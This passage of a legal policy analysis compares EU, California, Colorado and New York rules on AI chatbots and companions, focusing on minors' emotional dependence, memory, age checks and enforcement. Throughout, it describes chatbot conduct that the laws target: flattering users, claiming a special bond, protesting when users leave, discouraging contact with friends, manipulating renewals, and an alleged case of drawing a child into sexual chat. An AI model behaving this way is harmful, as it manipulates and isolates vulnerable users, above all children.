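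Those rules would have to protect some very young users. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, whereas parents' answers suggested 26%. Among children of that age who used such tools, 14% said they confided in them. If the sample had similar numbers of each age, fewer than 40 children said this, so the percentage is rough. A minimum age would protect these children, but it would also exclude 12-year-olds who only want help with schoolwork.

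### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the KIDS Act covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that are accessible to minors. Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the definitions can include both dedicated companions and general-purpose assistants. It hardly matters whether ChatGPT is classed as a companion or a general chatbot, because both categories have the same duties. It matters more whether a product is covered at all. A tutoring app that discusses only algebra is conversational but perhaps not "general", and Roeingh finds the boundaries hard to predict.

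Providers would have four main duties:

- They must avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- Their systems may not, by default, reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- They must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring.
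- A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game may not start automatically or appear prominently. Minors must be able to opt out easily, and nobody may encourage them to use it.

The first duty depends on how a product interacts with users, so it applies whatever the provider says the product is for. It would apply to OpenAI if ChatGPT behaved like a devoted friend, even though OpenAI advises against emotional reliance. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock similarly warns that the proposal as a whole could also impose new obligations on companies whose services are not aimed at children.

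The duty in Article 14 also requires less evidence of harm than the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation. Likely dependence would be enough under Article 14, while the bans apply only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. The consumer organisation BEUC tested three chatbots, including Replika and Character.AI, and objects in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) that the significant-harm condition often excludes psychological harm.

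Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is narrower than her statement, since it doesn't forbid a chatbot to comfort a child or a child to enjoy its company. Roeingh describes the grey area as a chatbot acting upset when the child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing the child away from other people.

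A chatbot can also seem like a friend without doing any of this, by always being sympathetic and agreeable. This behaviour can come from how developers train the underlying model, and Roeingh sees a gap because Article 14 does not expressly address training. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the duty covers "system behaviors" whatever their cause. But a small firm that rents its model from another company may have little power to change those behaviours.

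Article 9 of the proposal deals with compulsive use and lists autoplay, endless feeds, notifications that pull minors back, and threats that they will lose benefits if they stay away. But it names only social media and video-sharing platforms. If a chatbot rewarded a teenager for 30 consecutive days of conversation, an authority would have to show under Article 14 that the reward helped to simulate a relationship, or use the Digital Fairness Act instead.

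### Should a chatbot forget what a teenager told it?

The restriction on memory is the most concrete of the four duties. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a chatbot brings up an argument with a friend that the user mentioned the day before, while most signs of dependence are harder to check. According to Recital 32, lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Memory also makes a chatbot feel like someone who knows the user.

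The safety exception is necessary because a chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from the day before could miss an emergency. It also requires the provider to keep some record of the most sensitive conversations, even if the chatbot may not use that record for anything else.

Two details could weaken the rule. If "by default" means that a minor can switch memory back on, many probably will, since memory is also useful for schoolwork. A teenager can also return to the same chat for weeks, and if that counts as one conversation, there would be no "earlier" conversation for the rule to cover.

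### Age checks and adults who have not proved their age

Providers would have to follow the design rules by default and could drop them only for users whom an age check shows to be over 18. The proposal calls these checks age assurance. They include verifying age, for example with an identity document, and estimating it, for example from a facial photograph. Chapter V sets out when a provider must verify age and when an estimate is enough.

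Under the default, providers would have to treat adults as possible minors until they pass an age check. Until then, the chatbot would not be allowed to simulate a dependency-forming relationship or, by default, remember past conversations. Oddly, adults would lose these protections by proving their age.

Schmon (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the law would put online services behind age gates, spread intrusive verification and undermine all users' privacy. Most large providers would presumably check ages, because many adults want an assistant that remembers their work. Schmon's concern is therefore justified, even though a provider could legally avoid checks by giving everyone the version designed for minors.

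### Can a provider show in advance that dependence is unlikely?

A provider must assess the risk of dependence before release, when nobody has used the product for long. Roeingh, citing the Commission's staff working document, notes that the problem may become apparent only across many innocuous interactions. For example, an AI companion might tell a lonely child that it missed them, promise to be there and invite them to come back when they feel misunderstood. A tester might find nothing wrong with any one of these messages.

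The word "likely" is ambiguous. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot and one in 1,000 becomes dependent on it. Dependence is very unlikely for any one of them, but the design will create about 1,000 cases. An authority that looks at individual risk might never find a breach, while one that looks at the total could find almost every popular chatbot in breach. The most workable test is probably whether a feature makes dependence more common than it would be in the same chatbot without that feature.

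Even that would be hard to test. If a provider tried a companion on 300 teenagers and none became dependent, the true rate could still be as high as 1% by the statistical rule of three, or 10,000 cases among a million users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a version with a 2% rate of dependence and one with a 3% rate, a provider would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group.

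A trial with children would also have to follow them for months, whereas the ChatGPT trial lasted 28 days. The provider might well replace the model before a longer trial ended. Few parents would want their child in the group that received the riskier version. A design can also affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old, so one trial might not be enough.

Providers would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They could run hundreds of long simulated conversations and count how often the chatbot protests at a goodbye, claims to miss the user or discourages contact with friends. Such tests are quick and would catch the crudest designs. They can show that a provider has removed known risks, but not how many real teenagers will still become dependent on the chatbot. The tests could also be too strict, since signs of overreliance were far more common than visible harm in the donated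 companion chat logs.

Monitoring after release could correct a bad prediction, but the exemption for micro and small enterprises weakens this safeguard for small companion apps, which may be the ones designed most openly to simulate a relationship. A larger provider would have to link a teenager's conversations to notice that the teenager has become dependent over three months, but Article 14 restricts the reuse of earlier conversations. The provider could argue that linking them falls under the safety exception, although this would still mean close surveillance of what minors say in private.

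The effect of a safety requirement depends on who bears the burden of proof. Schaefer (2026) writes in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* that the July expert report called for platforms to prove that their products are safe for young users. Taken literally, this would keep every companion away from minors, because no provider can currently prove that dependence is unlikely. If an authority instead had to prove that dependence was likely, the same lack of evidence would favour the provider.

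The Future of Life Institute supports covering companions and general chatbots in one framework, but its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) asks for protections that are clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice. A list of prohibited behaviours would partly meet these criteria. An outside tester can check whether a chatbot begs a child not to leave, even if nobody can yet measure the harm. The list would miss subtler designs, so the general duty would still be useful.

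### Enforcement and fines under the KIDS Act

The Commission proposes to use existing regulators rather than create a new one. Authorities that enforce the DSA would supervise social media, video platforms and app stores, while those that enforce the AI Act would supervise AI companions and general chatbots. Most of these authorities are national, with the Commission and its AI Office involved where relevant.

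OpenAI would therefore answer to the Commission for ChatGPT's search service under the DSA and to the AI Act's supervisors for ChatGPT's behaviour towards minors. This could work well if the authorities share what they learn. Otherwise, OpenAI might submit one risk assessment about minors to the Commission and a rather different one to the AI Act's supervisors.

IO+'s *Meta, OpenAI face crackdown under new EU Kids Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 6% of revenue, which matches the ceiling in the DSA. The article appeared before the Commission presented the proposal, so the figure is weak evidence of what the proposal contains. Chatbots could face a different ceiling because their supervision would follow the AI Act.

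### The Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's main law on unfair commercial practices is a 2005 directive, which each country applies through its own legislation. The Digital Fairness Act would turn it into a directly applicable regulation and add a chapter with nearly twenty new duties. Article 10 would forbid traders to design or operate an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The article would also prohibit interfaces that are otherwise likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour.

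The DSA has a similar rule, but only for online platforms and with large exceptions. Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, so a companion app with 5,000 users would have the same duty as ChatGPT. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it through delegated acts.

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. In cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

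### Is a conversation part of an interface?

For emotional reliance, the most important question is whether an "online interface" includes what a chatbot writes or only the buttons, menus and notifications around it. EU action on addictive design has so far concerned the features around content. In its preliminary findings against TikTok, for example, the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. If authorities treated chatbots the same way, the Digital Fairness Act's rules on addictive features would apply to a companion app's notifications and daily rewards but not to the warmth of its replies.

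There is a good argument for a broader reading. The DSA, whose wording Article 10 largely copies, defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps. A chatbot is software that people operate through conversation. If someone tries to cancel a subscription in the chat and the chatbot urges them to stay, it would be strange to exclude that message because it is a sentence instead of a button. Article 10 also covers how a trader operates an interface, so the ban need not be limited to screen layout.

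The proposal may also help apply consumer law, which protects people's commercial decisions, to chatbot conversations in which the user buys nothing. Article 3(3) clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty about leaving could therefore distort a protected decision even if the service is free.

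On the broader reading, Article 10 would cover conversation that manipulates people, such as false claims of loneliness or pressure not to log off. It would be much harder to apply to an assistant that listens patiently and answers kindly, because the assistant may do both without deception or pressure. The KIDS Act's test of likely dependence could apply to that assistant, but Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act has no such test.

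Article 5(3) might help adults in difficulty somewhat. The assessment of whether a practice is unfair would take account of vulnerability that results from a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair someone's judgement. A recent bereavement could well qualify, and severe loneliness might too. This wording is broader than the AI Act's "specific social or economic situation", but an authority would still have to identify an unfair practice.

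The advertising rules also matter now that OpenAI shows adverts to some European users. Article 12 would prohibit adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health information. It would stop an assistant's provider from using a conversation about depression to target adverts, except where the DSA's existing rules on platform advertising already apply. Loneliness is not a health condition, so conversations about it might fall outside the ban. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it.

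### Reactions to the proposals and their present stage

Children's rights groups have mostly been favourable. Eurochild, a European network of such groups, welcomed both proposals but said that parts of the Digital Fairness Act need further scrutiny. Sibony and colleagues find significant advances in the Digital Fairness Act, but criticise it for limiting the Commission's power to update the list of banned practices to digital ones. They leave open whether the proposal would adequately protect consumers where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) are involved.

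Companies may have a fair complaint that the Digital Fairness Act would give them too little time to comply. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that requires interface changes across the consumer internet. A provider can redesign a cancellation page in that time, but retraining a model to be less ingratiating, and checking that it stays so over long conversations, could take longer. However, the final text may not be finished for some time, and companies can already see what the Commission wants.

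Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act when it appeared in November 2026, and organisations were still submitting feedback on the KIDS Act in December. Parliament's earlier support for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions suggests that some members will try to make the KIDS Act stricter. Neither law is likely to affect chatbots soon.

### If both laws passed unchanged

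The KIDS Act might incidentally protect A, the adult who began with work email. Until A proves they are over 18, the assistant must treat them as a possible minor, so by default it could not remember last night's conversation. But A also uses the assistant for work, where memory is useful, so A has a good reason to pass the age check and give up the protection. After that, A would rely on the Digital Fairness Act, which should stop the assistant from manipulating A into staying, at least if the assistant's replies count as part of the interface. It would probably not affect an assistant that is merely kind and always available.

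B, the 16-year-old, would benefit most. B is old enough to open a social media account without a parent, but the chatbot rules apply until 18. The assistant's provider would have to assess the risk of dependence before release, avoid designs likely to create it and monitor the results, even though B came for help with schoolwork. B could still confide in the assistant every night, but the law would make the assistant less likely to remember B's troubles or claim to understand B better than friends do. B should not be able to switch these protections off just by falsely claiming to be an adult.

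C's companion could hardly work under the default rules, because C wants a relationship and the app would have to forget C after each conversation. The small firm would therefore probably verify that its customers are adults, and Article 14 would then no longer protect C. The Digital Fairness Act would still apply, because it has no user threshold and covers companions as well as assistants. The firm could sell C an artificial partner but could not use it to trick C into renewing the subscription. If the app priced gifts for the partner in a virtual currency, it would have to show their price in real money.

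## California's companion chatbot law

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026, while the EU's KIDS Act is still a proposal. The California law covers chatbots based on how they can relate to a person, regardless of what their makers sell them for. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the older American model, instead covered systems based on the decisions they helped to make.

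### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's Act treated a system as high-risk if it played a substantial part in a "consequential decision" about someone, in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Developers and the businesses using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal on 14 May. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government.

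The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Instead, businesses must tell consumers when automated tools materially influence a consequential decision, and give them more information if the outcome is bad for them (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

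Neither version covers emotional reliance, because an assistant that a user confides in every night makes no decision about that user's job, loan or housing. The EU's high-risk list has the same gap. Colorado now has a separate chatbot law, which requires companies to estimate the age of people who use publicly available conversational AI.

### "Capable of meeting a user's social needs"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people address in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because the definition does not mention marketing or intended purpose, a company cannot escape it just by calling its product a work tool.

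This test depends on how a product can interact with a person, so a product built on a small model can meet it as easily as one built on a frontier model. Despite the word "capable", the test has little in common with a compute threshold.

The statute says a chatbot may meet social needs "including by" showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. It is unclear whether a chatbot must have both features or whether they are only examples. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) take the definition to require an ability to recall past interactions. If they are right, a provider could probably take its assistant outside the law by removing the assistant's memory. Doing so would at least change the product, whereas a provider can leave the EU's high-risk tier by changing how it describes its product.

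The definition's main weakness is its breadth. The statute does not define "social needs," and almost any modern chatbot can keep someone company if asked, so the law's scope depends heavily on the exclusions.

### Business tools, video games and smart speakers

The statute excludes a bot "used only" for customer service, a business's operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. A bank's help bot is clearly excluded. An assistant that drafts someone's work emails might also be excluded as a productivity tool, but not once that person confides in it, because it is then no longer used only for productivity.

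Read literally, this exclusion could stop applying to the bank's bot the first time a customer tells it about a divorce. A court would more likely ask what the bank deployed the bot to do, which would bring something close to intended purpose back into the law. That question matters less for ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers it for almost any use.

A video game character is exempt if it can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. This exemption also depends on what the character can do, so a studio that connects one to an unrestricted language model may lose it.

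The exclusion for voice devices covers stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, provided they do not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response. An older smart speaker that sets timers qualifies easily, but a speaker that remembers its owner's troubles and asks about them the next day probably does not.

### Are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini covered?

No court or state agency appears to have settled this question. The wording suggests that all three are covered, since they can hold warm, personal conversations and providers now commonly give assistants memory. Eichen and Leong conclude that the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill with the same definition, states that models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion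 chatbots. It points to their emotional language, their memory of earlier chats, their tendency to flatter and a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

The best evidence for a narrower reading comes from another committee, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary. Its *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), written while the Assembly was considering the original bill, described companion chatbots as "specifically designed" to meet emotional or social needs and gave Replika and Character.AI as examples. Its *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) called them systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support. A company could argue that legislators had only dedicated companion chatbots in mind.

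That argument has become harder to make. Legislators did not include the words "designed" or "marketed" in the definition, and in 2026 they reused it unchanged in Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT. It would be very odd if that law did not apply to ChatGPT.

The companies' conduct also suggests that they expect the law to cover them. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), OpenAI backed the law and discussed how it would treat ChatGPT's memory. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also joined the negotiations, and that Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. Anthropic would hardly have needed an exemption if the law did not cover its product. But none of this is a legal admission, and a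 company that supports a bill can still dispute its scope in court.

### One conversation or several months?

SB 243 puts its duties on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. As the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out, this includes businesses that did not develop the chatbot themselves. The statute has no threshold for revenue or number of users, so a small firm that rents a model from another company has the same duties as OpenAI.

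| Duty under SB 243 | Who benefits | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is an AI | Anyone | When a reasonable person would take it for a human |
| Maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm, with referrals to crisis services | Anyone | When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and remind the user of this and to take a break at least every three hours | Users the operator knows are minors | During a conversation |
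| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | Users the operator knows are minors | During a conversation |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Anyone | When a user opens the service |
| Report crisis referrals and suicide protocols to the state every year | The public | From 1 July 2027 |

The definition refers to a relationship across multiple interactions, but the law doesn't require operators to look at how that relationship develops. The break reminder comes closest, but it applies to one continuing session. A teenager who confided in a chatbot for 45 minutes a night would spend about 90 hours with it over four months and might never see a reminder.

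Disclosing that a chatbot is artificial is unlikely to help much either. Research quoted in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggests that many users know their companion is artificial and still find the relationship meaningful.

The annual reports will cover a longer period, but they will only count crisis referrals and describe protocols. A company could have thousands of heavily dependent users and report nothing about them if none expressed suicidal thoughts. The figures may also be hard to compare. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but Daily Journal notes that the statute offers no guidance on which methods are suitable.

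The suicide protocol is the most valuable of these duties. An operator without one may not let its chatbot engage with users, and this protects adults as well as minors. But the protocol covers only whether a chatbot refers someone to help, not whether it becomes that person's closest confidant, as Raine's family alleges ChatGPT did.

### Who can sue

Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. The statute does not define what counts as a single violation. If every missed break reminder counted separately, a user who could show an injury could claim $100,000 for 100 missed reminders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* mentions that the possibility of large claims has drawn early attention.

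Private suits don't fill the gap in the duties, though. A person who became isolated after months of nightly conversations could sue under SB 243 only if the operator had broken one of the law's rules and that violation had caused the injury. An operator that had made the required disclosures and maintained its suicide protocol probably wouldn't have broken any of them.

One suit that relies on California's chatbot law concerns PolyBuzz, an app for chatting with AI characters. Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (2026) reports that a California mother filed it in early December against Google's parent company and the app's developer, Cloud Whale Interactive Technology. She alleges that her nine-year-old daughter found the app through a YouTube advert and that a character then drew her into sexually explicit conversations. The complaint also alleges negligence and product liability.

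If the facts are as alleged, the case will test how much SB 243 requires. Its duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age. The mother says her daughter indicated in the chat that she was under 13, but the company may argue that a message to a chatbot did not give it that knowledge. The rule on sexual content is also narrow. It covers explicit images and statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, so an explicit written role-play might not break it. It is also unclear whether Google, which runs the store where the girl downloaded the app, is an "operator".

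California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. SB 243 provides no civil penalties and gives the attorney general no specific power to enforce it. It leaves other laws in place, so product liability suits such as the Raine family's can continue.

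### From a vetoed ban to Adam's Law

A stricter bill, AB 1064, reached Governor Gavin Newsom the same autumn as SB 243. It would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual interaction, among other things. Newsom vetoed it. In a message quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he said California could not prepare young people for AI by preventing them from using it, and he promised to build on SB 243 instead.

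In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) proposed a ballot measure that would have addressed manipulation through emotional dependency. They dropped it after child safety and civil society groups objected that legislators should write the rules. SB 1119, now called Adam's Law, built on that proposal. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

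The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and greatly expands the duties towards anyone under 18. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit minors to start doing the following on 1 July 2027:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce those they find
- turn off push notifications and, with an exception for older teenagers, memory of earlier conversations
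- limit a child to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the setting
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging emotional reliance, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or discouraging breaks

The last of these duties deals with reliance more directly than anything in SB 243. It also forbids claims to understand a child through a "special or unique relationship", which is close to what Raine's family says ChatGPT told him. Unlike the KIDS Act's general test of likely dependence, California's list names behaviours that a tester can look for in a transcript, so a prosecutor does not have to first show how many children became dependent. But the law does not say how a company should distinguish comforting a child every night from encouraging the child to rely on that comfort.

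The time limits are unusual because they depend on observed use. They are easy to check but are a poor guide to what a child is doing. A teenager who works on algebra with a chatbot for two hours would reach the daily limit, but one who confides in it for half an hour every night would not come close. The limit also applies separately to each operator, so a child who has used ChatGPT for two hours could switch to Gemini.

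The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may apparently turn memory on by default for them if it has effective safeguards, including controls that stop the chatbot from returning to topics it has identified as risky for them. OpenAI argues that memory helps with long school projects and lets a chatbot recognise worrying patterns. Both points are reasonable, though memory also helps a chatbot seem like a friend.

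#### What legislators removed

The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in July would have done more to produce evidence about reliance. It would have required operators to consider data from actual use in their risk assessments and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final text contains neither requirement. An operator must still describe how it evaluated harms before release, but nothing specifically requires it to follow teenage users for several months afterwards.

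The July version called for an independent audit every year. The final law requires the first by January 2029 and then one every two years, and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. Industry groups had complained about the cost, particularly for start-ups. But the exemption also covers many dedicated companion apps, including some that may be openly designed to encourage attachment.

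Late amendments also narrowed when families could sue, according to Gizmodo. A child must have suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". A teenager who has drifted away from friends may find such distress difficult to prove. Public prosecutors have a stronger remedy, since they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. One negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost up to $50 million.

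Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. It sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties appear to end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of their replacements don't start until July. For the six months in between, California will apparently have fewer specific duties to protect children who use companion chatbots than it had in 2026.

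### How age changes the result in California

The law probably covers A's assistant, which Colorado's Act and the EU's high-risk list would not. But its duties hardly affect A's nightly habit. A already knows that the assistant is an AI, and the suicide protocol matters only if A mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Adam's Law adds nothing for a confirmed adult. If A uses a phone app, the phone's operating system will normally pass on A's age bracket, so A is unlikely to receive the children's version by accident. Browser users may have to prove their age another way.

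SB 243 does little for B, because 45 minutes of homework and conversation will not trigger its three-hour reminder. B's protection improves considerably in July 2027, when the operator will have to find out B's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong expect that asking for a date of birth will not be enough. The assistant should then not encourage B to rely on it or claim a special understanding of B. At 16, however, B may still have an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. If B's family lived in Colorado, the age check might be similar, but California's other protections would not apply.

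The law plainly covers C's companion. The small firm must disclose that the companion is an AI if C could be misled, maintain a suicide protocol, and report on that protocol from 2027. None of these duties limits how attached C becomes. If the firm excludes minors, Adam's Law requires it only to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. The firm could still design the companion to tell C every evening that nobody else understands C as well, and neither California chatbot law specifically forbids that for an adult.

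## New York's limits on chatbot features and the dispute over definitions

New York's rules for AI companions took effect in November 2025, two months before California's companion chatbot law. They require little more than a notice and a suicide protocol. A second law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further for users under 18. From 1 January 2027, it will forbid twelve kinds of chatbot feature for these users, in general-purpose assistants as well as companions. Other states also passed chatbot laws in 2026, and companies lobbied over the few words that determine which products such laws cover.

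### The 2025 law

New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these criteria with "and", a chatbot that never asks about feelings unprompted seems to fall outside it, however attached its users become.

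Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) calls New York's definition behaviour-based, unlike California's, which depends on what a chatbot can do. But the provider's intentions also matter, because New York's law excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), as published by Public.Law, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The three-hour reminder applies to adults too, whereas California required it only for known minors. The other duty, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, is to have a protocol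 for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day and users cannot sue, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* (2025).

### What S9051B forbids

The new statute, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people address in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That describes nearly every modern chatbot. The legislature kept the 2025 definition of an AI companion as one example of a covered system but dropped its exclusions. A tool for efficiency, research or technical help is now exempt only if the operator offers it solely for that purpose and it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The law therefore covers ChatGPT, which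 can respond on almost any topic.

An operator may not give a minor a chatbot with features that:

1. suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
2. state or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
3. present its replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals
4. flatter the user
5. raise the user's emotions without being asked
6. use what the user disclosed about health, wellbeing or personal matters in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before
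7. deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and appropriate adults
11. put user engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
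12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material

The limits on opinions, flattery, emotional questions and memory are more contentious than the rule against promoting suicide to children, because they cover things that assistants do in ordinary conversation. The stricter January draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have stopped chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me".

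An operator may offer the forbidden features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to check. A user of unknown age therefore gets the minor's version. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier draft, that the age-check mandate contradicted the bill's "actual knowledge" standard. The two can be reconciled in the final text. An operator has to check, so it cannot choose to remain ignorant, but it does not break the law if a 17-year-old gets past a proper check.

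Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, an operator may accept a user's own statement about age only when the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the age data immediately after the check unless another law requires it to keep them.

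Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to pay damages, give up profits, or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them. The statute has no exemption for small firms. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a brand using a licensed model in its own chat window is also an operator, so it cannot leave compliance to its supplier.

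### Changing the chatbot without banning it

Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 because it might have stopped minors from using useful products. New York avoids that problem by regulating features. A 15-year-old can keep using ChatGPT for algebra, but OpenAI must switch off simulated emotion, flattery and some uses of memory. Nobody has to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion or a study tool, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that a child became dependent.

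The features are hard to define because they are largely things a chatbot says. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy, says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Brinsa relays an example from her organisation in which a child confides something and the chatbot replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be either encouragement or forbidden flattery.

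Some of the rules may also be easy to satisfy by rewording. For example, a chatbot could replace "I think your second paragraph is weak," which looks like a personal opinion, with "The second paragraph needs evidence," and give a student the same help. A company could remove every "I feel" and "I think" and still offer a chatbot that responds patiently at any hour. It is unknown whether removing those phrases would reduce emotional reliance.

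A company's liability depends on what counts as a violation. The statute defines an unsafe feature by what it does "at any point" in an interaction, and the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether a single stray reply is enough. Suppose minors in New York have ten million conversations with an assistant and one in 10,000 contains some flattery. If each of those counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million. The company could argue that a stray reply is not a "design feature", a decent but untested defence. California's Adam's Law mostly requires "reasonable measures", along with risk assessments and audits. New York requires no such assessments, so a careful company has no obvious procedure to cite in its defence, and the state will learn little about whether the restrictions work.

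#### Yesterday's conversation

At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The bill's text is narrower, as Brinsa points out, because it restricts the use of old information but does not ban storing it.

The twelve-hour limit also covers a single chat that goes on for weeks, which the EU's proposed KIDS Act might not. But New York's memory rule lacks the KIDS Act's exception for safety. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. The problem would be more serious if a teenager had mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before. The attorney general can make rules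 to carry out the law, but a rule probably could not create an exception the legislature left out.

### The words that put ChatGPT in or out

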